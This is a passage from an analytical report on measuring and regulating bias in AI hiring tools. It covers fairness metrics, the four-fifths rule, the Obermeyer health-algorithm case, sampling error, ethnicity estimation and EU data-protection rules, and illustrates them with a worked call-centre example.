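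Many developers don't produce such documents. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which found that only 44.2% of the site's models had a model card, the equivalent of a datasheet for a model. Many of these models are probably hobby projects, so the figure may not reflect practice at firms that sell hiring tools. A legal duty has not guaranteed documentation either. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but Blankvoort and colleagues found five such summaries when they searched in January 2026. Enforcement had not yet begun, and providers of older models had until August 2027 to comply.

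### When better data narrow the gap

Whether more data would help depends on why a model makes more errors for one group than for another. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag split each group's error rate into three parts. *Variance* is error that arises because the model would have come out differently with another sample of records. *Bias*, here in the narrow statistical sense, is consistent error by a model that is too simple or otherwise unable to fit the group's pattern. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available variables. The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in each part:

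gap = |(V₁ − V₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (N₁ − N₂)|

Suppose the call-centre tool is wrong about 22% of older applicants and 12% of younger ones, with the following invented breakdown in percentage points:

| Part of the error | Older | Younger | Difference | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 8 | 1 | 7 | More records |
| Bias | 5 | 3 | 2 | A model that fits the group better |
| Noise | 9 | 8 | 1 | More informative variables |
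| Total | 22 | 12 | 10 | |

Doubling the number of records often cuts variance roughly in half. With four times as many records of older employees, the variance for that group would fall from 8 points to about 2, and the gap from 10 to 4. Even with unlimited records of both groups, 3 points of the gap would remain. Reducing those 3 points would require a different model or new information about each applicant, such as a work sample result.

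Chen, Johansson and Sontag tried the method on predictions of income, deaths in hospital and book ratings. They concluded that collecting more data can often reduce discrimination without making the model less accurate, whereas constraining the model to equalise its errors may reduce accuracy. The method could also give standards a better requirement than a fixed quota. A provider could train its model on a quarter, a half and then all of the records, and plot the error for each group. If the error for older people is still falling when all the records are used, more records of older people would probably help. If it has levelled off, the provider needs to find another way to reduce it.

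In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues trained models to recognise diseases on chest X-rays, varying the proportions of men and women in the training data. The models did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the data, average performance on it was significantly lower than with equal numbers. Because the researchers changed the mix themselves, this is strong evidence that the mix affects performance on that task. The finding probably applies less well to hiring, where the labels are often judgements by people who may be prejudiced.

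In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023), Guha and colleagues tested common automated methods for finding and repairing missing values, outliers and probable labelling errors. Across five research datasets and more than 26,000 model evaluations, cleaning made no significant difference to fairness or accuracy in most cases. When it did affect fairness, it was more likely to worsen it than improve it, especially if the researchers had not chosen the method carefully. They also found that missing values were more common in some disadvantaged groups, but that poor data quality in general was not linked to group membership.

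Cleaning data could do harm. If most of a call centre's employees have under five years of work experience, a program that looks for outliers may flag a 55-year-old's 30 years as an error and replace the figure with the average. The data would then score better on an overall measure of outliers, even though the model had lost correct and useful information about older people. Checking the results of cleaning separately for each group would take little effort, and a standard could easily require it.

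In more recent experiments, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model on clean data and added errors only to the test data. Data quality scores and the model's performance fell together as they added errors. This shows that a working model does worse when it receives bad inputs, but not whether cleaner training data would have produced a better model. The researchers also scattered most of the errors at random. In real records, errors may be concentrated in one group, and a model's overall performance can improve while its performance for that group falls behind.

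All these methods, including the breakdown by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, measure error by comparing each prediction with the recorded label. If the label itself is unfair, a model can have small and equal errors for every group and still discriminate.

### The health-care algorithm

The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offered extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was in the top 3%, and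 asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm did not use race. It was designed to predict future health spending, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the label was spending rather than health. Given the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave low scores to sick people who seldom saw a doctor.

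The study's most quoted result is the rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing spending with a closer measure of need, but the original study produced it in a simulation using the existing scores. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure therefore shows how large the disparity was.

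To test the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained new models on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total spending, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing one column of the training data nearly doubled their share, but it remained far below the 46.5% in the simulation.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The two teams then built a version that predicted a combination of health and spending, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This shows that the algorithm could be repaired without collecting records of new people, but the results come from stored data and don't show how many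 more Black patients later received care.

A data standard's measures for three of the four criteria would probably have missed the problem, since spending data can be complete and correct to the cent. Black patients made up 12% of those in the study, and even if that share had been too low, adding more would only have made the model's estimate of their lower spending more precise. Suresh and Guttag's second engineer ran into the same problem when adding data on women to a model trained on biased ratings.

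Relevance is more promising because it depends on the purpose. Past spending is highly relevant to predicting costs but less relevant to finding the sickest patients. Under Article 10, a provider would have to write down the assumption that spending measures need. A careful reviewer might then ask whether spending measures need equally well for Black and white patients, and could find out by comparing spending with diagnoses and laboratory results, as the researchers did. The draft bias standard might lead to the same question, since ETUC says it covers unintended bias and bias from design choices.

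But writing down an assumption doesn't test it. A provider could write that spending is a reasonable indicator of need, as many people in the industry believed, and stop there. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to name the proxies a system uses and explain why they represent its social goal. They argue that nobody could then have treated the choice of spending as a minor technical matter. That seems too optimistic if an explanation is all the rules require. A standard would have been much more likely to work if it had required the provider to check the label against a second measure, separately for each group. The hospital had such a measure in its medical records, but the call-centre company would have to create one, for example by having several people assess the same recorded calls without knowing who took them.

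### How practitioners deal with the rules

Even a good standard depends on the people who apply it. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and two co-authors, 2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models, in fields such as banking, health and transport, and four held legal and compliance roles at audit firms. The interviewers asked them about their daily work and about three invented situations: a model that performs worse for some groups, a dataset of unclear origin, and an approaching audit.

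Most knew the EU's data protection rules well and the AI Act less consistently, but they lacked a way to turn legal principles into engineering tasks. Fixes for unfair results rarely had clear criteria for success, so teams had to decide themselves how much accuracy to give up. They usually tested fairness with improvised scripts, and none of their organisations had a unified set of tools that would meet Article 10. One data scientist at a bank said that when a model proved unfair, the business still wanted it to go live, and the release became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision".

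Responsibility was often unclear too. Data passed through several teams, and those at the end could not tell who had checked what. One interviewee said that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean going through five teams and seven tools. Another had assumed that the legal department was reviewing certain procedures, while that department assumed the technical team was handling them.

These accounts also weaken the case for relying on datasheets. Interviewees knew about them, but teams usually wrote such documents after the work was done, and the documents soon went out of date. A practitioner in finance spent weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language. Several interviewees admitted they could not produce all the documentation an audit would require. One engineer said the team could show what it had tested in the past month,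 but not what had happened at every step.

The study is small and relies on what people say about their work, which may differ from what they do. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and at industry events, and the sample leans towards large companies. Smaller firms may well find the rules harder, since interviewees said that only large organisations could afford to build their own tools. The researchers also chose people with some compliance experience, so the typical developer may be less prepared than this group.

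The interviewees wanted checklists, templates and simple explanations of what regulators expect. A finished prEN 18284 could provide much of that, and clear criteria would help an engineer argue for delaying a launch. Time and attention after the launch are harder to standardise. One compliance specialist said some teams treated the legal department's approval of the first design as permission to do whatever they wanted until the next major review.

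## Measures of fairness and why a standard must choose among them

Wang, Groth and their co-authors found that the practitioners they interviewed rarely had clear criteria for deciding when a model was fair enough to release. That decision is difficult partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare how a tool treats two groups, and the same tool can pass one comparison and fail another. A standard on bias has to specify which comparison counts or leave that decision to someone else.

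### Four ways to compare two groups

An examiner can calculate the four most common measures from a confusion matrix. In the formulas below, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and TN and FN are the numbers of true and false negatives. The last two columns give the results for the invented call-centre tool.

| Measure | What should be equal across groups | Formula | Men | Women |
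|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: the share of all applicants whom the tool invites | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 41% | 26% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: the share of suitable applicants whom it invites | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 55% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate: the share of unsuitable applicants whom it invites | FP / (FP + TN) | 15% | 7% |
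| Predictive parity | Precision: the share of invited applicants who are suitable | TP / (TP + FP) | 78% | 85% |

The tool fails all four measures if they require exact equality. It sets a higher bar for women, so it misses more of the suitable ones, invites fewer of the unsuitable ones and is right more often about those it invites. Someone who looked only at precision might conclude that the tool works better for women.

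Some tests combine measures. *Equalised odds*, for example, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. *Calibration* applies to scores instead of decisions. It requires that among applicants with the same score, such as 70, the same share be suitable in each group.

### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio expresses demographic parity as a single number:

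impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The ratio for women at the call centre is 0.63, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), covers groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity. Four US agencies adopted it in 1978 to help decide which hiring tests to investigate. If a test had no adverse impact, the employer did not have to show that it predicted job performance. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the studies needed to show this are complex and expensive, so employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 0.8.

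The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination. Courts have ruled for employers with ratios below 0.8 and against employers with ratios above it. In its guidance on AI hiring tools, *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC repeated that the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers are mistaken to use it to ensure that a product complies with the law.

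The ratio is a crude measure of fairness, even leaving aside sampling error. An employer that invites 2% of women and 3% of men has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, although the rates are one percentage point apart. An employer that invites 90% of women and 99% of men has a ratio of 0.91 and passes, although it rejects women at ten times the rate of men. The ratio also depends on who applies. A recruitment campaign that attracts many inexperienced women can lower it, while a reputation for discrimination can raise it by deterring all but the strongest women.

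Raghavan and Kim see further problems when developers use the ratio as a target while building a model, because developers can game it. The call-centre tool could reach a ratio of 1 by inviting 60 more women at random, which would do little for the suitable women it overlooks.

The rule may lose its official status. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel opinion behind the Justice Department's attack on the guidelines, cites the example of New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected that the EEOC would rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies could continue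 to apply them. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that claims by private individuals and claims under state law also survive the opinion.

### Why the measures conflict

A developer might hope to avoid choosing by building a tool that passes every test. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this is usually impossible when base rates differ. Her proof rests on an equation that holds for any group in which the tool selects at least one person correctly:

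FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, TPR is the true positive rate, and p is the base rate. FDR is the false discovery rate, the share of selected people whom the tool selected wrongly, and equals 1 minus precision.

The equation follows from counting invitations in a group of N applicants, of whom pN are suitable. The tool invites TPR × pN of the suitable applicants. If 20% of its invitations are mistakes, it makes one mistake for every four correct invitations. In general, it makes FDR / (1 − FDR) mistakes for each correct invitation. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct invitations gives the number of unsuitable applicants invited. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N unsuitable applicants in the group gives the false positive rate.

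Now suppose the tool has the same true positive rate and the same precision in two groups. The last two factors in the equation are then equal, so any difference in p has to produce a difference in the false positive rate. The following table shows this for two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 30%:

| | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 300 | |
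| Suitable and invited | 400 | 240 | |
| Unsuitable but invited | 100 | 60 | |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | No (impact ratio 0.6) |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% | No |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity and predictive equality. Correcting either failure would make it fail another measure. If the tool invited 80 more unsuitable people from Group B, the false positive rates would match at 20%, but precision for that group would drop to 63%. To match the selection rates, it could invite 500 people from Group B. Even if these included all 300 suitable applicants, the other 200 would be unsuitable, so precision could be no higher than 60%.

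This conflict was behind a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were accurate. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these base rates differed, the error rates could not all match between the groups if precision was equal.

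The equation also implies that if precision and the true positive rate had each been the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The gap ProPublica found was wider because COMPAS also gave high-risk ratings to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did. Changing the cut-off would not have removed the imbalance, which persisted across the range of cut-offs Chouldechova examined.

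### When the conflict disappears or shrinks

If base rates are equal, the equation allows a tool to satisfy all four measures. In the call-centre example, 40% of both men and women are suitable, so the provider can't claim that the tool's unequal results were mathematically unavoidable. A perfect tool, which invites every suitable applicant and nobody else, would also avoid most of the conflict between measures. It would still fail demographic parity when base rates differ, inviting 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B.

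The recorded base rates may be wrong. If managers underrated people in Group B, half of that group might be suitable too, and the apparent conflict would come from the ratings.

The proof rules out exact equality, but a standard can allow some tolerance. Suppose the developer raises the cut-off for Group A and lowers it for Group B. The tool now invites 380 suitable and 82 unsuitable people from Group A, and 252 suitable and 78 unsuitable people from Group B. For Groups A and B respectively, the true positive rates are 76% and 84%, precision is 82% and 76%, and the false positive rates are 16% and 11%. All three gaps are below ten percentage points, whereas the false positive rates were 11.4 points apart before. The impact ratio improves to 0.71, which is still below four-fifths. In the United States, this remedy would be unlawful if the groups were defined by race or sex, because Title VII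 bars employers from using different cut-offs for such groups on employment tests.

Better prediction narrows the gap in false positive rates without separate cut-offs. If precision were 95% in both groups and the true positive rate stayed at 80%, the false positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.8%, only 2.4 percentage points apart. Group A's rate would still be 2.3 times Group B's, as before. The tool would pass a test that allowed a difference of five percentage points but fail one that required the rates to be within a fifth of each other. A standard therefore has to specify whether its tolerance is a difference or a ratio, as well as how large it may be.

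### Which measure suits which decision

Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool that meets a statistical criterion can still do harm, depending on how it is used. One way to choose a measure is to ask which mistake hurts the people being assessed. When a system selects people for a job or extra medical care, the main harm is missing someone who should have been selected, which is a reason to compare true positive rates. False positive rates are a reasonable comparison for fraud investigations or longer sentences, where the main harm is wrongly flagging someone. Amsterdam had to make such a choice for its welfare screening model.

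The cost of wrong flags can be worked out for a simple sentencing policy. If everyone rated high-risk receives the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum, Chouldechova showed that the average difference between two groups of people who would not reoffend is:

difference in sentence = (maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

With a two-year sentencing range and false positive rates of 20% and 8.6%, harmless people in the group with the higher rate would serve about 2.7 months more on average than those in the other group. If a high-risk rating led to help instead of punishment, the same imbalance would give them more help.

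Predictive parity matters most to people who rely on the result, such as judges and recruiters, because they want a rating to mean the same thing for every group. But it does not protect people the tool overlooks. If the call-centre tool invited only ten women and eight were suitable, its precision for women would be 80%, close to the figure for men, even though the tool had missed 152 of the 160 suitable women.

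Demographic parity is the most disputed of the four. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. It requires only the decisions and each person's group, so an employer can calculate it without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, and prejudiced ratings can't distort it. But it ignores suitability. If the groups differ in the share who can do the job, equal selection rates require the employer to pass over suitable people in one group or invite unsuitable people from the other.

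An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw a Facebook advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its system looks for the people most interested in an advertisement, in effect defending unequal selection on the grounds that base rates of interest differ. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the system discriminatory in February 2025, and the French equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October, as Napolitano recounts. Past segregation in these jobs may help explain any difference in interest, so treating that difference as a neutral fact would help preserve the segregation.

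Raghavan and Kim recommend using several measures, especially before a tool goes on sale. A court examining past decisions may have little data beyond selection rates, while a provider or auditor testing a model during development can also see labels and scores. For the call-centre tool, they could use these to compare true positive rates, but only among past employees.

### How standards handle the choice

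*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act names no measure of fairness. The existing international documents offer more guidance but don't choose a measure either. ISO/IEC TR 24027, the technical report on measuring bias, is a catalogue of measures. In CEN-CENELEC's European edition (2023), the assessment chapter has sections on the confusion matrix, equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, followed by one on other metrics. Predictive parity, the measure Northpointe relied on, has no section of its own.

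ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers how to treat bias in models that sort people into categories or predict a number. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), lists techniques for adjusting data and training, and has a section on setting acceptance criteria at the start of a project. CEN approved it provisionally for three years, and CEN's members are to say after two years whether it could become a full European standard.

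The draft of prEN 18283, the planned European standard on bias, sets out a procedure. According to Napolitano, it acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every measure at once and requires the provider to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age;
2. choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice;
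3. fix the tolerated error before testing;
4. record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The provider has to show that the system is acceptable, so a lack of evidence counts against it. For the call-centre tool, the provider might identify the risk that suitable women miss out, choose equal opportunity and allow a gap of five percentage points. The test would show a gap of 25 points, and the tool would fail. If the provider had not set the limit before the test, it could see the result and then declare 25 points tolerable.

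Testing is required for the data and the system's output but only recommended for real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore comply without checking whom recruiters invite after seeing the scores. *It's complicated* (2025) warns that fairness standards can create a false sense of safety if their tests cover only part of the problem.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government body that sets telecoms standards, went further towards a single verdict. Its standard TEC 57050:2023, issued on 7 July 2023 according to OpenGov Asia (2024), covers how to assess, rate and certify AI systems for fairness. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) describes software that carries out the standard's three steps. A questionnaire first rates the risk of bias from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) in seven areas, including data, deployment and human oversight. The user then selects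 measures and thresholds suited to the sector, and the software tests the model.

The results feed into two formulas. The Bias Index (BI) shows how far a model's results on n measures (M) are from those of a baseline model regarded as fair (M′). The Fairness Score (FS) combines the indices for m protected characteristics:

BI = √[(1/n) × Σ(M − M′)²]

FS = 1 − √[(1/m) × Σ BI²]

If the baseline has no gaps between groups, the call-centre tool's gaps between men and women (0.15 in selection rate, 0.25 in true positive rate and 0.083 in false positive rate) give a Bias Index of 0.175. If the tool also had no gaps by age or disability, its Fairness Score would be 0.90 out of 1, even though it turns down 45% of suitable women. The score is easy to compare and print on a certificate, but averaging can hide serious discrimination against one group. A certificate would be more informative if it also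 gave the worst result for any group.

Agarwal, who works for India's telecoms department, also co-wrote *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), which presents the TEC standard as a common reference for regulators, auditors and developers. Neither account shows that certified systems treat people more equally than uncertified ones.

### Whether companies should define fairness

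Napolitano objects that the European draft leaves AI companies to decide what "fair" means. The provider of the call-centre tool, for example, could choose predictive parity on the grounds that recruiters need to be able to trust every invitation equally, and fix a tolerance of ten percentage points in advance. The tool's precision is 78% for men and 85% for women, so it would pass, even though it rejects 45% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men.

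Fixing the tolerance before testing is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because developers usually run many informal tests while building a model. By the time of the official test, the provider may know roughly which measures the tool will pass. The description of the draft in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) adds to this concern, because the bias it covers includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording doesn't exclude bias that only applicants object to, but it describes the problem from the companies' point of view.

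Supporters of a flexible standard can reply that no single threshold fits every use. A limit on differences in false positive rates makes sense for fraud investigations but would not protect suitable applicants from rejection. The groups at risk also vary by use. In a mobile network, for example, AI could disadvantage people because of where they live or which device they own, according to *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025), a proposal to extend the Indian standard. A simple threshold can also be misread, as when developers came to treat the four-fifths rule, a guide for investigators, as a test of legality.

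This is a good argument against one threshold for all AI systems, but a weak one against setting rules for each use. A standard for hiring tools could make equal opportunity the default measure, set a maximum gap and require providers to justify any departure. It could also require them to report all four measures, with the underlying counts, so that an authority could see what a provider's preferred measure leaves out. The call-centre provider would then have to report true positive rates of 80% and 55% alongside its favourable precision figures. Someone would still have to choose the maximum gap, and a legislature would have a stronger claim to do so than a technical committee.

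Publishing the bias profile would help even if companies still chose the measure. Under the current draft, only the provider and the authorities see the profile, and Napolitano notes that applicants have no right to know in advance which measure a provider chose or what gap it considers acceptable. If the profile were public, equality bodies, trade unions and competing firms could challenge a choice that merely suited the provider before the tool had rejected thousands of people.

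## How far the result of a bias test can be trusted

The figures in a published bias profile may be inaccurate. A test covers a limited number of people, so chance affects the result, and the tester may not know which groups those people belong to. Some employers now use language models, AI systems that learn from huge collections of text, to read CVs. When these models are tested, the result also depends heavily on how the tester words the question.

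### Sampling error

Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 200 men and 7 of 50 women. The selection rates are 20% and 14%, so the impact ratio is 0.70 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the tool would have passed.

A *confidence interval* gives a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For an impact ratio, statisticians usually work with the logarithm:

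standard error = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

95% interval = from ratio ÷ e^(1.96 × standard error) to ratio × e^(1.96 × standard error)

Here a and b are the numbers of people selected from groups of size n₁ and n₂. If the tool selects 7 of 50 women and 40 of 200 men, the standard error is 0.378 and the interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.47. In the long run, the tool might select women at anywhere from a third of the men's rate to nearly one and a half times that rate.

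Suppose a large job platform selects 20% of 200,000 men and 19% of 50,000 women. The ratio of 0.95 passes easily, but the gap is almost certainly real. A *significance test* calculates the probability, called the *p-value*, that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. Here the p-value is about one in two million, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05.

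| People selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval | Four-fifths rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 men, 7 of 50 women | 0.70 | 0.33 to 1.47 | Fails | 0.33 |
| 246 of 600 men, 104 of 400 women (the call-centre tool) | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.77 | Fails | Below 0.00001 |
| 40,000 of 200,000 men, 9,500 of 50,000 women | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | Passes | Below 0.00001 |

A standard needs both a significance test and a limit on the *effect size*, which is the size of the gap. Under the four-fifths rule alone, the small employer's result depends on whether one woman is selected. If the standard used only a significance test, the small employer would pass even though its tool may well be biased, and a company with millions of applicants could fail over a gap of a tenth of a percentage point. But small gaps can still affect many people. On the platform, a gap of one percentage point means that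 500 fewer women are selected than at equal rates.

Under the US guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) describes significance tests as more consistent than the rule. It also raises the question of whom to compare, which a confidence interval cannot settle. If a fire service recruits from all of New York City to serve Brooklyn, an examiner could compare its staff with the population of the city or of the borough, and the results may differ.

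A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a tool is fair. If the true selection rates were 20% for men and 14% for women, a test on 200 men and 50 women would detect the difference only about one time in seven. To detect it four times in five, the employer would need about 1,600 men and 400 women. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several significance tests and found them of limited value in small samples for this reason.

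The rule for inconclusive results therefore affects how much evidence a provider has to collect. If a tool fails only when the whole interval lies below 0.8, a provider can pass by testing few people. A stricter rule would pass a tool only when the whole interval lies above 0.8. Even a tool that selected exactly 20% of both groups would then need about 620 applicants in each group to pass. The stricter rule would fit the draft European bias standard, which counts a lack of evidence against the provider, but small firms would find it hard to meet.

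### Small and combined groups

Combining characteristics leaves few people to test, just as it leaves few records for training. If 10% of the 400 women who applied to the call centre are 50 or older, and 8% of those older women belong to a particular ethnic minority, the combined group has about three women. That is too few to show whether the tool treats such women fairly. The company would need almost 200,000 applicants to reach 620 of them.

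Testing each characteristic separately can miss disparities between groups defined by a combination of characteristics. Suppose white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply in equal numbers, and a tool invites 40%, 20%, 20% and 40% of them respectively. It invites 30% of each sex and 30% of each race, so the impact ratios for sex and for race are both 1. But it invites white women and Black men at half the rate of the other two groups, an impact ratio of 0.5.

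*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) uses census data to list combinations of race and sex that each make up less than 2% of New York City's population. A group with a 2% share would have 20 members among 1,000 applicants. If the tool selected 4 of those 20 and 196 of the other 980, both selection rates would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for their ratio would run from 0.41 to 2.42.

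Small groups can also distort the results for other groups, because the impact ratio compares each group with the one selected most often. If a tool happens to select three people from a group of five, that group's selection rate of 60% becomes the benchmark. A group of 500 with a selection rate of 20% then has a ratio of 0.33. A standard can prevent this by setting a minimum size for the benchmark group.

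Testing many groups creates false alarms too. With 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 level, a perfectly fair tool has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here, but that makes real bias in small groups even harder to detect.

A provider can enlarge the sample by combining records from several employers, but the result is reliable only if the provider first compares applicants within each employer. Suppose one employer invites half of all applicants, whatever their sex, and another invites a tenth. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the combined rates are 42% for men and 18% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.43, although neither employer treats the sexes differently.

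### When nobody knows an applicant's ethnicity

All these calculations require a record of who belongs to which group. Employers usually know applicants' sex or can guess it from a first name, but often don't know their ethnicity. They may not have asked, because of data protection law or the fear that a rejected applicant will claim they used the answer. If they do ask, some applicants decline to answer, and those who expect discrimination may decline most often.

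The United States is also collecting less official data on its workforce. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers. In December, it voted two to one to end the reports, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The reports covered employees, so they could not show how a tool treated applicants, but the agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

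An examiner without records can estimate ethnicity from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the ethnic make-up of everyone who has a given surname and adjusts it for the neighbourhood:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to Group B and 70% to Group A, and members of Group B are four times as likely as members of Group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Group B and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for Group A, so the applicant's chance of belonging to Group B is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

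Assigning each person to their most likely group produces errors that can hide bias. Suppose a tool invites 320 of 800 people in Group A (40%) and 60 of 200 in Group B (30%). The true ratio of these rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The examiner wrongly places 40 people from each group in the other, and the tool invites them at the same rates as the rest of their true groups. The estimated Group B then has 64 invitations among 200 people (32%), and the estimated Group A has 316 among 800 (39.5%). The ratio rises to 0.81, so the tool passes.

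The errors can also exaggerate bias. Group B members who live in areas where Group A predominates may be richer than the rest of their group, and the tool may favour them as a result. If it invited 20 of the 40 Group B members whom the examiner misclassified, and 40 of the other 160, the estimated ratio would be 0.69. A larger sample doesn't remove either error. To correct for them, the examiner needs to know the true ethnicity of at least some applicants.

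Estimates also work badly for people of mixed heritage and people who changed their surname when they married, and they don't help with most disabilities. New York's regulator forbids the use of estimates in its published answers on the city's hiring audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports that in later exchanges the regulator appeared to accept estimates for test data, but not for employers' historical records.

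### Sensitive data under EU law

EU law normally bars companies from using *special categories* of data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not included, so the call-centre tool's provider can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. Using a guess at someone's ethnicity probably requires special permission, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal such a characteristic indirectly.

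Article 10(5) of the original AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The regulation's explanatory text gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and can shut some groups out of public services. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties, but providers of high-risk systems can rely on Article 4a before their main duties begin, so that they have time to prepare.

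A company must secure the data and later delete it. It must also use techniques such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and record who has access and why no other data would have been enough.

The wider permission is controversial. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires strict necessity from every company it covers, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still lists the provisions on sensitive data among those that weaken or complicate existing safeguards in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). A company can't measure ethnic bias accurately without knowing people's ethnicity, but records of ethnicity could harm those people if they leaked.

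Article 4a doesn't oblige applicants to disclose anything, so data may remain scarce. The ban on sharing the data is another obstacle, because the call-centre company has the applicants' details and the provider has the expertise. The company could run the test itself and send the provider only the totals for each group. That works for large groups, but if only one applicant is deaf, the total for deaf applicants would reveal that person's result.

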